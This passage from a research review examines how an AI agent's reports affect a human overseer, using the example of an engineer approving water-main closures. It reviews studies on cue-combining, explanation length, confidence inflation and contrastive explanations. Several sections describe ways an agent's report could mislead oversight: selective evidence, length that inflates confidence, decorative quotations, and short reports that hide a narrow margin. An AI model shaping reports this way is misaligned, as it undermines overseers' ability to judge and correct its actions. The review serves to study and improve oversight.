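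Experts can also do more than add up separate factors. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks described by 11 factors. Both relied substantially on combinations, interpreting one factor differently depending on the level of another. Two brokers can't show what is typical, and the study doesn't establish that using combinations improved their ratings, but it is evidence against treating every expert's judgment as a simple sum.

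Experience doesn't always teach people which cues are relevant, though. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers now broadly agree that decision-making expertise develops only under certain conditions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein named two: a reasonably regular environment and enough practice with feedback to learn its patterns. A duty engineer gets plenty of both with routine pump trouble, but very little of either with cracked mains if her district has one every few years.

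### Simple weighted sums

If people know which cues matter but combine them badly, it should help to let them choose the cues and let arithmetic do the combining. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected evidence for this. A linear model here is a weighted sum of cues. Dawes calls it "proper" if a researcher has chosen the weights that best fit the outcomes, and "improper" if the weights come from anywhere else, including giving every cue the same weight. (The cues have to be on a common scale first, or a test marked out of 800 would swamp a grade out of 4.)

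The table compares the average human judge with two kinds of sum. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| What people had to predict | Average judge | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
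| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses under an invented formula | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. The last column overstates how well the best weights predict, because researchers fitted them to the same cases they then scored. When they tested fitted weights on new cases, equal weights did better in three of the four comparisons Dawes gives. The 0.19 figure is weak evidence because it comes from only 23 students.

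In a study of Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each, and rated its overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had recorded did predict it when a statistical model combined them.

Exact weights matter little because sums with different weights usually agree. If X and Y are unrelated cues, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. But each weight must correctly reflect whether its cue counts for or against. Dawes adds that a higher value on each cue must count in the same direction whatever the values of the others.

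Interactions that meet this condition do little harm. The ellipse formula multiplied size, shape and greyness together in pairs, so how much each one mattered depended on the others. But increasing any of them always raised the value, and a plain sum came very close to the right answer (0.97).

The pump decision breaks the condition, because isolating the main helps when the main is cracked and can do harm when it is sound. No set of weights can get all eight cases right. Take the two cases where she should start the pump in spite of a drawback:

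- The main is sound, nobody has isolated it and the bypass is closed.
- The main is cracked, a crew has isolated it and the bypass is open.

Now take two cases where she should leave it off:

- The main is cracked, nobody has isolated it and the bypass is open.
- The main is sound, a crew has isolated it and the bypass is closed.

Both pairs contain the same facts (one sound main and one cracked, one isolated and one not, one bypass open and one closed), so any points system gives them the same combined total. It therefore can't place both cases in the first pair above the threshold for starting the pump and both cases in the second pair below it. If an agent listed the three facts as separate reasons, each with its own weight, the engineer could not add them up in any way that gave the right answer in all four cases.

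Dawes's critics also complained that correlations ignore how much worse some mistakes are than others. He replied that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, for which a good ranking is enough. That reply is weaker when an agent asks an overseer to approve one action. Adding up the reasons gives her the margin, but she still has to decide how large it must be, given that wrongly closing a main may be far worse than a late repair.

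### Deciding by one good cue

Some decisions may not require adding up considerations. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested a rule called Take The Best on the question of which of two German cities is larger. A person who has heard of only one city picks it. Otherwise she checks the most reliable cue she knows. If it points to one city, she picks that city and ignores all other cues. If not, she checks the next cue. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the top division, which gives the right answer in 87% of the pairs where only one city has a team.

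A computer simulated people who knew varying amounts about the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and judged them using nine cues. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, Take The Best was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for counting the cues in each city's favour and 65.7% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue. Take The Best looked up an average of only 5.9 of 20 possible pieces of information.

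Two other sums, which also subtracted points for each cue a city lacked, got only about 62% right. A familiar city lost points this way, while a city the simulated person had never heard of lost almost none, so the sum often favoured the unknown city. A report that tallies the reasons against each option could go wrong in the same way if the agent has investigated one option much more thoroughly than the other.

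The simulation shows that such a rule can work, but not that people follow it. *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, a critique, argues that quick rules succeed only because they approximate what rational norms would recommend, and that other methods are at least as plausible as accounts of what people do. Cities are also an easy case in one respect, because having heard of a city was a good clue to its size (right about 80% of the time, according to a survey of students). But Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention a medical example in which three yes-or-no questions sorted heart attack patients into high and low risk more accurately than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables.

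How safe it is to ignore the other cues depends largely on whether they could change the answer. Suppose the strongest cue has a weight of 8 and the others have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The others total only 7, so they can never outweigh the strongest, and a person who looks only at that cue will always reach the same answer as someone who adds up all four. If the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 2, the weaker cues can outweigh the strongest by 8 to 4.

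How much accuracy a person loses by relying on one cue also depends on how much new information the other cues contain. Suppose each of five sensors points to the right explanation 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time, 14 percentage points more than a single sensor. If all five take their data from the same gauge, the other four add nothing.

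Rare cues can matter more than these scores suggest. In the German cities, being the national capital was a perfect guide to which city was larger, but it helped with only about 2% of the pairs, so dropping it would hardly lower the score. A dialysis clinic on the main might be relevant in just as few closures. Gigerenzer and Goldstein counted every mistake equally, but overlooking the clinic once could do more harm than all the engineer's other mistakes in a year.

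### From four chunks to four reasons

The rule "no more than four reasons" takes its number from experiments in which people had to remember meaningless items with nothing in front of them. An overseer can reread the report on her screen, so the limit doesn't carry over directly. It still matters within a single sentence. If the agent refers to "the second of the faults above, unless the valve mentioned earlier is shut", she has to keep several things in mind to work out what the sentence means.

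A single reason can take up several chunks of working memory, depending on who is reading it. To check "The tank will run dry before the tanker arrives", a trainee has to relate the size of the tank, how fast people are using the water and when the tanker will come. An experienced engineer may know the tank well enough to hold all of this as one chunk, "about three hours". The same four-line report could therefore fit easily into one person's working memory and overload another's.

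If the reasons interact, four may already be too many. By the 1998 count, three interacting facts and the decision use up a person's capacity, and the graph experiment found that even people used to such data did worse when a fourth factor was added. Putting the facts in writing saves the engineer from remembering them, but she still has to combine them in her head unless the agent also sets out the cases. If the reasons are separate, the limit on working memory is no reason to stop at four, or at ten. It may still be better to give fewer, since extra reasons take time to read and can make a person more confident without making her more accurate.

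Dawes's results depended on people choosing the cues and saying which way each one pointed, then leaving the adding to a formula. An agent that picks its own considerations and asks the overseer to weigh them reverses these roles, doing the part people are good at and leaving her the part they are bad at. If she decides by the first good reason she comes to, the agent has also chosen that reason.

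## Do fuller explanations improve judgement or only confidence?

A short report can let the agent choose which reason the engineer sees. A fuller report seems like an obvious remedy, because the sensor history, the age of the main and an account of how the agent weighed them would give her more information to check the decision against. Psychologists have long studied whether people judge better with more information, and the first experiments did not involve AI.

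### More facts, same accuracy

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students a case study of a man called Joseph Kidd. The first of its four parts introduced Kidd in a few lines, and the others covered his childhood, his years at school and college, and his army service and later life. After each part, the judges answered the same 25 questions about Kidd, such as how he felt about his mother. They chose from five answers and stated how likely they were to be right, from 20% (a pure guess) to 100%. The correct answers came from facts about Kidd's life, but as Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* explains, the judges had to infer them from a general impression of his personality.

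After the first part, the judges were right 26% of the time and on average thought they had a 33% chance of being right. After the last part, they were right 28% of the time and on average thought they had a 53% chance. The psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the students'. The judges also changed fewer answers as they read on, about 13 of the 25 after the second part but only about 8 after the fourth.

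The details of Kidd's childhood may not have helped with the questions. Paul Slovic, who also ran the study of stockbrokers, avoided this problem in a 1973 study by letting the experts choose their own information. He showed eight experienced horse-race handicappers a list of 88 facts that appear in a horse's racing record. Each handicapper picked the 5 facts he would most want, and then the 10, 20 and 40 he would want if he could have more. They then predicted the results of 40 past races, with the horses' names removed, once at each level of information. Their accuracy was about the same with 40 facts as with 5, but their confidence rose steadily as they got more facts.

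In *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence* (2008), Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie asked people who knew American college football well to predict the winners of games. Participants saw statistics about the two unnamed teams in five batches of six and made a new prediction after each batch. Their accuracy hardly improved as the statistics accumulated. A statistical model using the same numbers did become more accurate, so the later batches contained useful information.

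| Study | Information, first to last | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp | 1 part of the case, then 4 | 26% to 28% | 33% to 53% |
| Slovic | 5 facts per horse, then 40 | about 17% throughout | just under 20% to just over 30% |
| Tsai, Klayman and Hastie | 6 statistics per game, then 30 | about 64% to 66% | about 69% to 79% |

Learning more raises a well-calibrated person's average confidence only as much as it raises their accuracy. Suppose the engineer is 70% sure of a diagnosis, and rightly so. A new sensor then gives her a reading that points to the correct diagnosis 70% of the time, independently of what she already knows. The reading will agree with her 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and she should then be 84% sure. It will disagree 42% of the time, and she should then be only 50% sure. Her average confidence is still 70% (0.58 × 84% + 0.42 × 50%).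 Her accuracy is also still 70%, because even a reading that disagrees gives her no reason to prefer the other diagnosis.

If instead she accepts the readings that agree with her and explains away the ones that don't, her average confidence will be 0.58 × 84% + 0.42 × 70%, or 78%. She will be more confident but no more accurate. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie offer a different account, that people don't allow for how little of the extra information they can use. Both accounts could be true, and people's limited ability to combine several facts at once makes theirs more plausible.

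In all three experiments, people answered the same questions repeatedly. Answering a question four times might raise confidence even with no new information, and participants may have assumed that the experimenter expected them to become more confident. These possibilities make the exact size of the increase uncertain, but they don't explain why the extra facts did so little for accuracy.

### What explaining a claim does to belief in it

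The engineer's report will contain an argument for a conclusion as well as facts. Derek Koehler reviewed the effect of such arguments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). In one experiment he covered, Lee Ross and colleagues had students read the case history of a real psychiatric patient and then explain a possible event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide or a decision to run for political office. Although the researchers made clear that they didn't know whether the event had happened, the students thought it more likely than people who hadn't explained it did.

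Koehler argues that a person who explains a claim has to treat it as true for a while. Meanwhile, she sees the problem in terms of the claim, reads ambiguous evidence as support for it, and looks for more supporting evidence. This would produce the lopsided updating in the sensor example. Asking people to also explain a competing outcome tends to weaken the effect, which fits his account because it makes them look at the evidence from the other side.

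Most participants in this research wrote or imagined the explanation themselves, whereas the engineer reads one written by the agent. The effect might be weaker for her because reading takes less effort, or stronger because the agent can write a better argument for the cracked main than she would have thought of herself.

An explanation can also make people feel they understand something better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. They asked people, mostly university students, to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, cylinder locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they answered a specific question about the device, such as how to pick the lock.

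The illusion was strong for devices and for natural processes such as tides. It was weak or absent for facts like the capitals of countries, for procedures like baking biscuits, and for the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they can see in a working device for something they know. A person looking at a zip can work out a good deal from its visible parts and doesn't notice how much she is relying on them.

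The illusion of explanatory depth applies to a burst water main because it is a mechanism with visible effects and hidden parts. But Rozenblit and Keil measured how well people thought they understood such mechanisms, and someone can overrate her understanding of a pump and still be right about whether it has failed.

### Longer explanations from language models

Only one of the experiments with AI systems here deliberately varied the length of explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people recruited online a set of questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. Some were multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and others were short-answer trivia. Most participants lacked the expertise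 to answer the academic questions themselves, so their estimates depended heavily on how the explanation read.

Language models assign probabilities to the words they might produce next, and researchers can use these to estimate a model's confidence in an answer. Users don't normally see this estimate. Steyvers and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns its answer a probability of 46%, while a person who reads its explanation puts it at 95%. They define the calibration gap as the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence match actual accuracy, and the discrimination gap as the difference between how well the model and people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

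In the first experiment, people read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. In the second, 179 people read explanations in nine versions, combining three lengths with three degrees of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. It could hardly have done so, because the model chose its answer before writing the explanation. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and people's knowledge of their own abilities, adds that the longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

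Greater confidence can lead to worse decisions even if people can still tell good answers from bad ones as well as before. In an invented example, 60 of an agent's 100 proposals are good. With short reports, the engineer is 70% confident in each good proposal and 60% confident in each bad one. With long reports, those figures rise to 80% and 70%. The gap is 10 points in both cases, so her ability to tell the proposals apart hasn't changed. But if she approves anything she is at least 65% confident in, she will reject all 40 bad proposals when the reports are short and approve all 40 when they are long.

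She could correct for this by raising her threshold to 75%, but only if she knew that long reports inflate her confidence, and by how much. The correction would be even harder if the agent wrote longer reports for some proposals than for others.

In the same experiment, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed when the wording at the start of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence, with uncertain wording for low-confidence answers. UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, presented this as the study's practical lesson. This remedy relies on the model's internal confidence being a good guide to whether it is right, which may not hold for a new kind of fault.

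Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to the engineer. First, the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who had learned from ordinary use to expect better would look overconfident, which affects the size of the overestimate but not the comparison between long and short explanations. Second, the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. A reader who trusts long answers will make fewer mistakes if the answers are usually right, but she will be no better at spotting the wrong ones.

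### Adding an explanation to an answer

The other experiments compared answers with and without an explanation, or compared kinds of explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effects of the AI system's answer and its explanation by revealing them one at a time. Twenty-seven master's students solved puzzles in which they had to find the rule that determines the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Each student chose an answer and rated her confidence from 1 to 5. She then saw the AI system's answer and could change hers, and finally saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or, when a different model supplied the answer, a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced that model.

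| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any AI output | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI system's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, while the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. The increase in confidence was statistically reliable but small, a twentieth of the scale's range. No group got a third chance to think about the puzzle without the explanation, so some of the increase may have come from the extra time. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped more when the AI system's answer was wrong, but with 27 students they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

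A second experiment, with 100 students, used separate groups and did not measure confidence. The researchers chose ten puzzles so that the AI system was right on six and wrong on four. Students with no help got 24.6% right, and those who saw the AI system's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Scores did not differ significantly between students who saw the answer alone and those who also saw a text explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities for each option, or among those three groups.

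A third experiment replaced the shapes with questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, which asks people to analyse short arguments. Here text explanations by ChatGPT-5 helped a great deal. Cohen and colleagues measured how often people went along with the AI system when it was right, and how often they found the correct answer when it was wrong:

| Task | Shown beside the AI system's answer | Accepted when right | Corrected when wrong | Overall accuracy |
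|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT questions | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

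The overall figure is 0.6 times the share accepted when right plus 0.4 times the share corrected when wrong, because the AI system was right six times in ten. It therefore depends on how often the AI system errs. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right nine times in ten, the explanations for the visual puzzles would come out ahead of the probabilities, by 77% to 72%. Yet people with explanations would still correct only 16% of the errors, compared with 37.5%. Overseers are there to catch errors, so overall accuracy could make the worse format look better. (In the visual puzzles these differences fell just short of statistical significance, so the example shows how the measure works and doesn't establish that probabilities are better.)

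The LSAT result is the best evidence here that explanations can improve judgement. People accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones, so they weren't just deferring more. They still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues did not report confidence for this task, so we can't tell whether people's confidence rose more than their accuracy.

A study that Koch reviews suggests that help from a language model may improve people's performance but leave them overconfident. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave people LSAT-style problems in two experiments, with 246 and 452 participants. In the first, those who could use a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison standard, but they overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People who do worst on a task normally overestimate themselves most, but with the model's help, people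 overestimated themselves by about the same amount at all levels of ability.

### Studies that found no change in confidence

Two other recent experiments found no effect of explanations on confidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers. Each participant saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and they could open two documents the verdict was based on. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 7.

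One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. The researchers kept the two kinds of explanation equally long for each claim. The groups did not differ significantly in confidence, trust or how often they used the verdict. Overall, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones.

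Participants without explanations opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, or the explanation and one document, often gave people enough information to decide. Their decisions were no worse, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and made contradictions easier to notice. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

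That is reassuring only if the explanation quotes the right passages. Warren and colleagues point out that a system could pick its evidence selectively, and that people might not notice when the documents are long. Participants who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. An engineer who trusts her agent may therefore be less likely to open the pressure log.

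Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this experiment as a chapter, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation. In the thesis, an explanation is "faithful" if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The other studies here mostly don't address this property.

The other null result comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 48 people read profiles of prisoners, adapted from real American court data, and decided whether to grant each one parole. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of how biased the AI system was against an ethnic group. Their accuracy was 60.2%, 59.4% and 59.8% respectively, and their average confidence was 16.60, 16.36 and 16.46, with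 no significant differences in either.

This experiment provides little evidence on whether fuller reports make overseers overconfident. The charts described the system's bias but gave no reasons for any particular recommendation. The researchers also made the recommendations right exactly as often as wrong and generated the charts at random, so neither could have improved a decision.

Daish and colleagues do report one improvement. Of the people whom participants refused parole, the share who had gone on to reoffend rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts as well. This improvement would matter if it were real, but the 45% figure is strange given an average accuracy of 60%. Half of the prisoners in each condition had reoffended, so anyone who was right in more than half of their decisions must also have been right in more than half of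 their refusals.

The likely cause is the number of decisions, which was 8 in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third. With only 8 cases, a few participants may have refused parole to one person or to nobody, which can pull the average down sharply. This happens less often with 32. The paper's main finding, that the charts made decisions fairer, has a similar weakness. It relies on the gap between a participant's accuracy for one group and for another, and the gap expected from chance alone falls by about half when there are four times as many decisions. The gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 24 points to 11. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but the pattern looks very much like what chance would produce.

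### Explanations that point to evidence

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced competitive trivia players, who wanted to win. The players formed teams with 16 AI agents built on various language models. For some questions, the players agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They discussed these before giving a final answer.

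The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% they would have reached by always choosing the better of the two agents' answers. Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

Reports should probably cite evidence, but we can't tell from this result whether citing clues caused people to switch. Gor and colleagues observed explanations the agents happened to produce, and they acknowledge that an agent may both explain better and be right more often when the question is easy for it. Few decisions seem to have depended on explanations. A researcher coded the reasons that teams gave for revising their answers, and 54.8% of the decisions were based on agreement between the agents, 35.0% on the players' own knowledge and 4.4% on an explanation.

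The study also compared the features that predicted whether an agent was right with those that predicted whether players chose its answer. Answers were more often right when a language model rated their explanations as coherent and as showing a good understanding of the question. Players were more likely to choose an answer if its explanation contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the strongest predictors of both.

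People seem to respond partly to signs of evidence that are easy to produce. An agent could fill its report on the water main with accurate quotations from the pressure log and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. An engineer would be impressed if they counted the quotations without asking whether a failed pump would produce the same readings.

### Why the findings differ

| Study | What varied | Confidence in what | Effect on confidence | Effect on judgement |
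|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and expressed certainty | The AI system's answer | Rose with length | None found for length |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | Explanation added | Own answer | Rose slightly | None found |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | Explanation or probabilities added | Not reported | Not reported | Better with the language model's explanations |
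| Warren and colleagues | Explanation added, and its type | Own decision | None found | None found |
| Daish and colleagues | Advice added, then bias charts | Own decision | None found | No change in accuracy |
| Gor and colleagues | Nothing, as the study was observational | Not compared | Not compared | More wrong answers given up when explanations cited clues |

Only Steyvers and colleagues tested whether longer explanations affect people differently from shorter ones. The other explanation studies compared having an explanation with having none, or one kind of explanation with another. Oskamp, Slovic, and Tsai and colleagues varied how much information people had, but they added facts, not arguments for an answer. The claim that fuller AI reports raise confidence without improving judgement therefore rests on one experiment with language models and older studies that point the same way.

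Even that experiment doesn't show which feature of longer explanations people respond to. A longer explanation may give more reasons, describe the same reasons in more detail, or just repeat them. In the studies of complex explanations, people liked extra words and detail even when the number of causes stayed much the same. If detail is what raises confidence, an agent could make the engineer more confident by describing a single reason in detail, and a limit on the number of reasons wouldn't prevent it.

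The studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely the AI system was to be right. Cohen and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their own answers, which in many cases they had just changed to match the system's. Warren and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their decision to use the verdict or do more research, so a high rating could come from someone who was sure she needed more research. The engineer's approval depends mostly on the first kind, because she needs to know whether the agent is right about the main.

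The null results are also weaker evidence against an effect than they appear. If adding explanations raised confidence in the fact-checking study by as much, relative to the scale, as it did in the visual puzzles, the increase would be 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Assuming participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point, a comparison between two groups of 69 people would detect this increase less than half the time. Warren and colleagues planned their sample to find medium-sized effects, and this one would be smaller. Cohen and colleagues could detect such a small change because they compared each student's confidence with her own a moment earlier.

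The difference in accuracy between the LSAT questions and the visual puzzles is too large for sample size to explain. Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that ChatGPT-5 may have explained arguments better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained shapes. They also point out that an LSAT explanation is in words, like the question, so a reader can compare the two directly. A reader checking an explanation of a visual puzzle first has to turn its sentences back into shapes.

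This second suggestion also fits some of the other results. Fact-checkers could open the documents, and explanations did not make them more confident. Trivia players could compare a cited clue with the question, and explanations that cited clues were associated with better decisions. Most of the people who judged academic multiple-choice answers could not check the explanations, and longer ones made them more confident. Koch reports that Moritz von Zahn and colleagues similarly found that explanations can improve people's sense of when to rely on a system if they make clear where its reasoning differs from their own. But this pattern was noticed after the fact in a few studies that also differ in their models, participants and tasks, and none of the researchers varied how easy an explanation was to check while keeping its length the same.

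If the pattern holds, some additions to the engineer's report would help her more than others of the same length. If it says "Gauge 7 lost half its pressure at 02:10, and gauge 8, beyond the pump, did not", she can look that up and compare it with both explanations. A paragraph on how soil enters a cracked main would be true even if this main were sound, and she probably knew it already.

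## Does a short contrastive report make the overseer too sure?

A contrastive report can be short, relevant and entirely true and still give the engineer no idea how close the decision was. It tells her why the agent would shut the main rather than keep it open, and little else. Such a report looks like a sensible alternative if fuller explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement.

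### Three steps from a full report to a short one

To write a short contrastive report, an agent first names an alternative to its decision, called the foil, such as keeping the main open. It then drops every consideration that applies equally to both options. Finally, it reports only the remaining considerations that make the most difference.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes a program that carries out the first two steps. It works on software agents that store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly (hence "BDI"), so the program can look up the reasons for an action. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen at work. The full explanation has six parts:

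- its goal was kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- a colleague who has coffee in her office was out
- it ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee
- it ranks using its own card above borrowing one

If someone asks why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the program keeps only the second and the last. Winikoff also ran the program on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, and the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanations had more than about ten parts.

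Naming one foil hides the other alternatives. An explanation of why the agent would shut the main rather than keep it open leaves out why it wouldn't close the valve halfway. If the engineer hasn't named a foil, the agent also has to guess which one she has in mind. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) sets out three clues people might use to guess this: what the asker expected beforehand, what came closest to happening, and what in hindsight should have happened. The paper's hypothesis is that the third is the best guide. If nobody names a foil, Winikoff's program instead keeps every reason that matters for at least one possible foil, which makes the explanation longer again.

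Leaving out what both options share doesn't change the margin between them, because the same amount comes off each side. But it can remove the reason for acting at all. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a rescue drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it flew there instead of charging because it wasn't at the station. This omits the low battery, which is a reason for both actions, and people clearly preferred the full explanation. Similarly, if the district's tap water is unsafe whether or not the engineer shuts the main, the agent's contrastive report will leave that out, and she may not think of sending bottled water.

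Keeping only the largest differences is the step that loses the margin.

### Eight considerations and half a point

Suppose the agent scores another closure on eight considerations. Each score measures how much better it is to shut the main than to keep it open, so a negative score favours keeping it open. The scores are invented for this example, and the engineer would agree with all of them if she saw them.

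| Consideration | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Soil getting into the supply | +4 | 4 |
| Water lost through the crack | +3 | 7 |
| Households without water | −2 | 5 |
| Long wait for a repair crew | −2 | 3 |
| A school without water | −1 | 2 |
| Low pressure in the next district | −1 | 1 |
| An old valve that may not reopen | −1 | 0 |
| Damage to the road | +0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent reports the two largest considerations: "Shutting the main will keep soil out of the supply and stop the loss of water." Both claims are true, and the agent picked them by size alone. Together they add up to 7 in favour of shutting the main, but all eight considerations favour it by only 0.5. A third line would have brought the total down to 5 and a fourth to 3, and the engineer would need to read seven lines to see it reach zero.

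The margin matters to her because it shows how much it would take to change the decision. Suppose she knows of a care home on the street that the agent has missed, and that it counts 1 point against the closure. The care home should reverse the decision, but it hardly seems worth raising when the apparent lead is 7 points.

The probability that shutting the main is the better choice depends on how far off the agent's total might be. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. A margin of 0.5 then gives a probability of about 57%, and a margin of 7 gives about 99%. An engineer who took the two reasons for the whole case would be almost certain that shutting the main is better, when the probability is only about 57%.

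Mistakes about near ties matter here because the scores have such large errors. If the scores were exact, these mistakes would matter little, because the two options would be almost equally good. As it is, finding out the true total before she decides would gain her about 1 point on average when the margin is 0.5, and about 0.01 points when it is 7. So the short report makes a phone call to the crew look about a hundred times less useful than it is.

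### Whether the missing considerations lean one way

This example is an unlucky one. If the eight sizes and the two large positive scores stay the same, but each of the other six considerations is equally likely to count for or against the closure, there are 64 possible combinations of signs. The average margin across them is exactly 7, which is what a reader would infer from the two-line report. Only one combination gives a margin of 0.5, and only one gives less, a margin of −0.5, in which case the agent would have proposed keeping the main open.

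A short report therefore needn't make the overseer too sure on average. But it still hides differences between cases, because the same two lines could appear with any margin from 0.5 to 14.5. An engineer could learn from experience how often such proposals turn out well, and so be well calibrated overall, but still not know which ones to check.

The overseer will be too sure on average if the missing considerations tend to count against the proposal and she doesn't allow for that. They may well count against drastic actions like closing a main, which often have one or two large benefits and many small costs to different people. They will also tend to count against the proposal if the agent reports the largest reasons *for* it instead of the largest reasons on either side. With scores of +4, −3 and +2, the agent would mention the 4 and the 2, which suggests a margin of 6 when the true margin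 is 3.

The clock and oil experiments suggest that people neglect what an explanation leaves out, and the study of irrelevant details about students suggests that listeners take a speaker's choice of details as a guide to what matters. These findings are reasons to expect an overseer to allow too little for what a short report leaves out, but none of the studies involved an overseer reading reasons for an action.

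### Answering the choice people were likely to make

The largest test of contrastive explanations in this report is by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They recruited 800 American adults online and kept 628 after removing people who had rushed, been distracted or apparently misunderstood the task. Participants picked the best of seven kinds of exercise for invented characters, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The correct answers were based on the judgements of an expert in kinesiology (the study of movement).

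Everyone answered five questions without help, then 14 with whatever help their group received, and then another five without help. The AI system was a simulation that gave the right answer on 10 of the 14. One group got no suggestions. Another got suggestions with one-sided explanations, which gave all the points in their favour. The other three groups got contrastive explanations, each group with a different kind of foil.

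The method for the main contrastive group closely follows the steps above. Buçinca and colleagues fitted a model to other laypeople's answers and used it to predict which wrong answer people would choose. That answer became the foil. For Natalie, the system suggested Pilates and the foil was resistance training. A program compared the two exercises' weighted scores on each aspect of the task and kept only the aspects where the scores differed. GPT-4 then put the result into words, writing that resistance training might build more muscle but Pilates was better for flexibility.

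| Help during the 14 questions | Right answers afterwards, without help | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | none given |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

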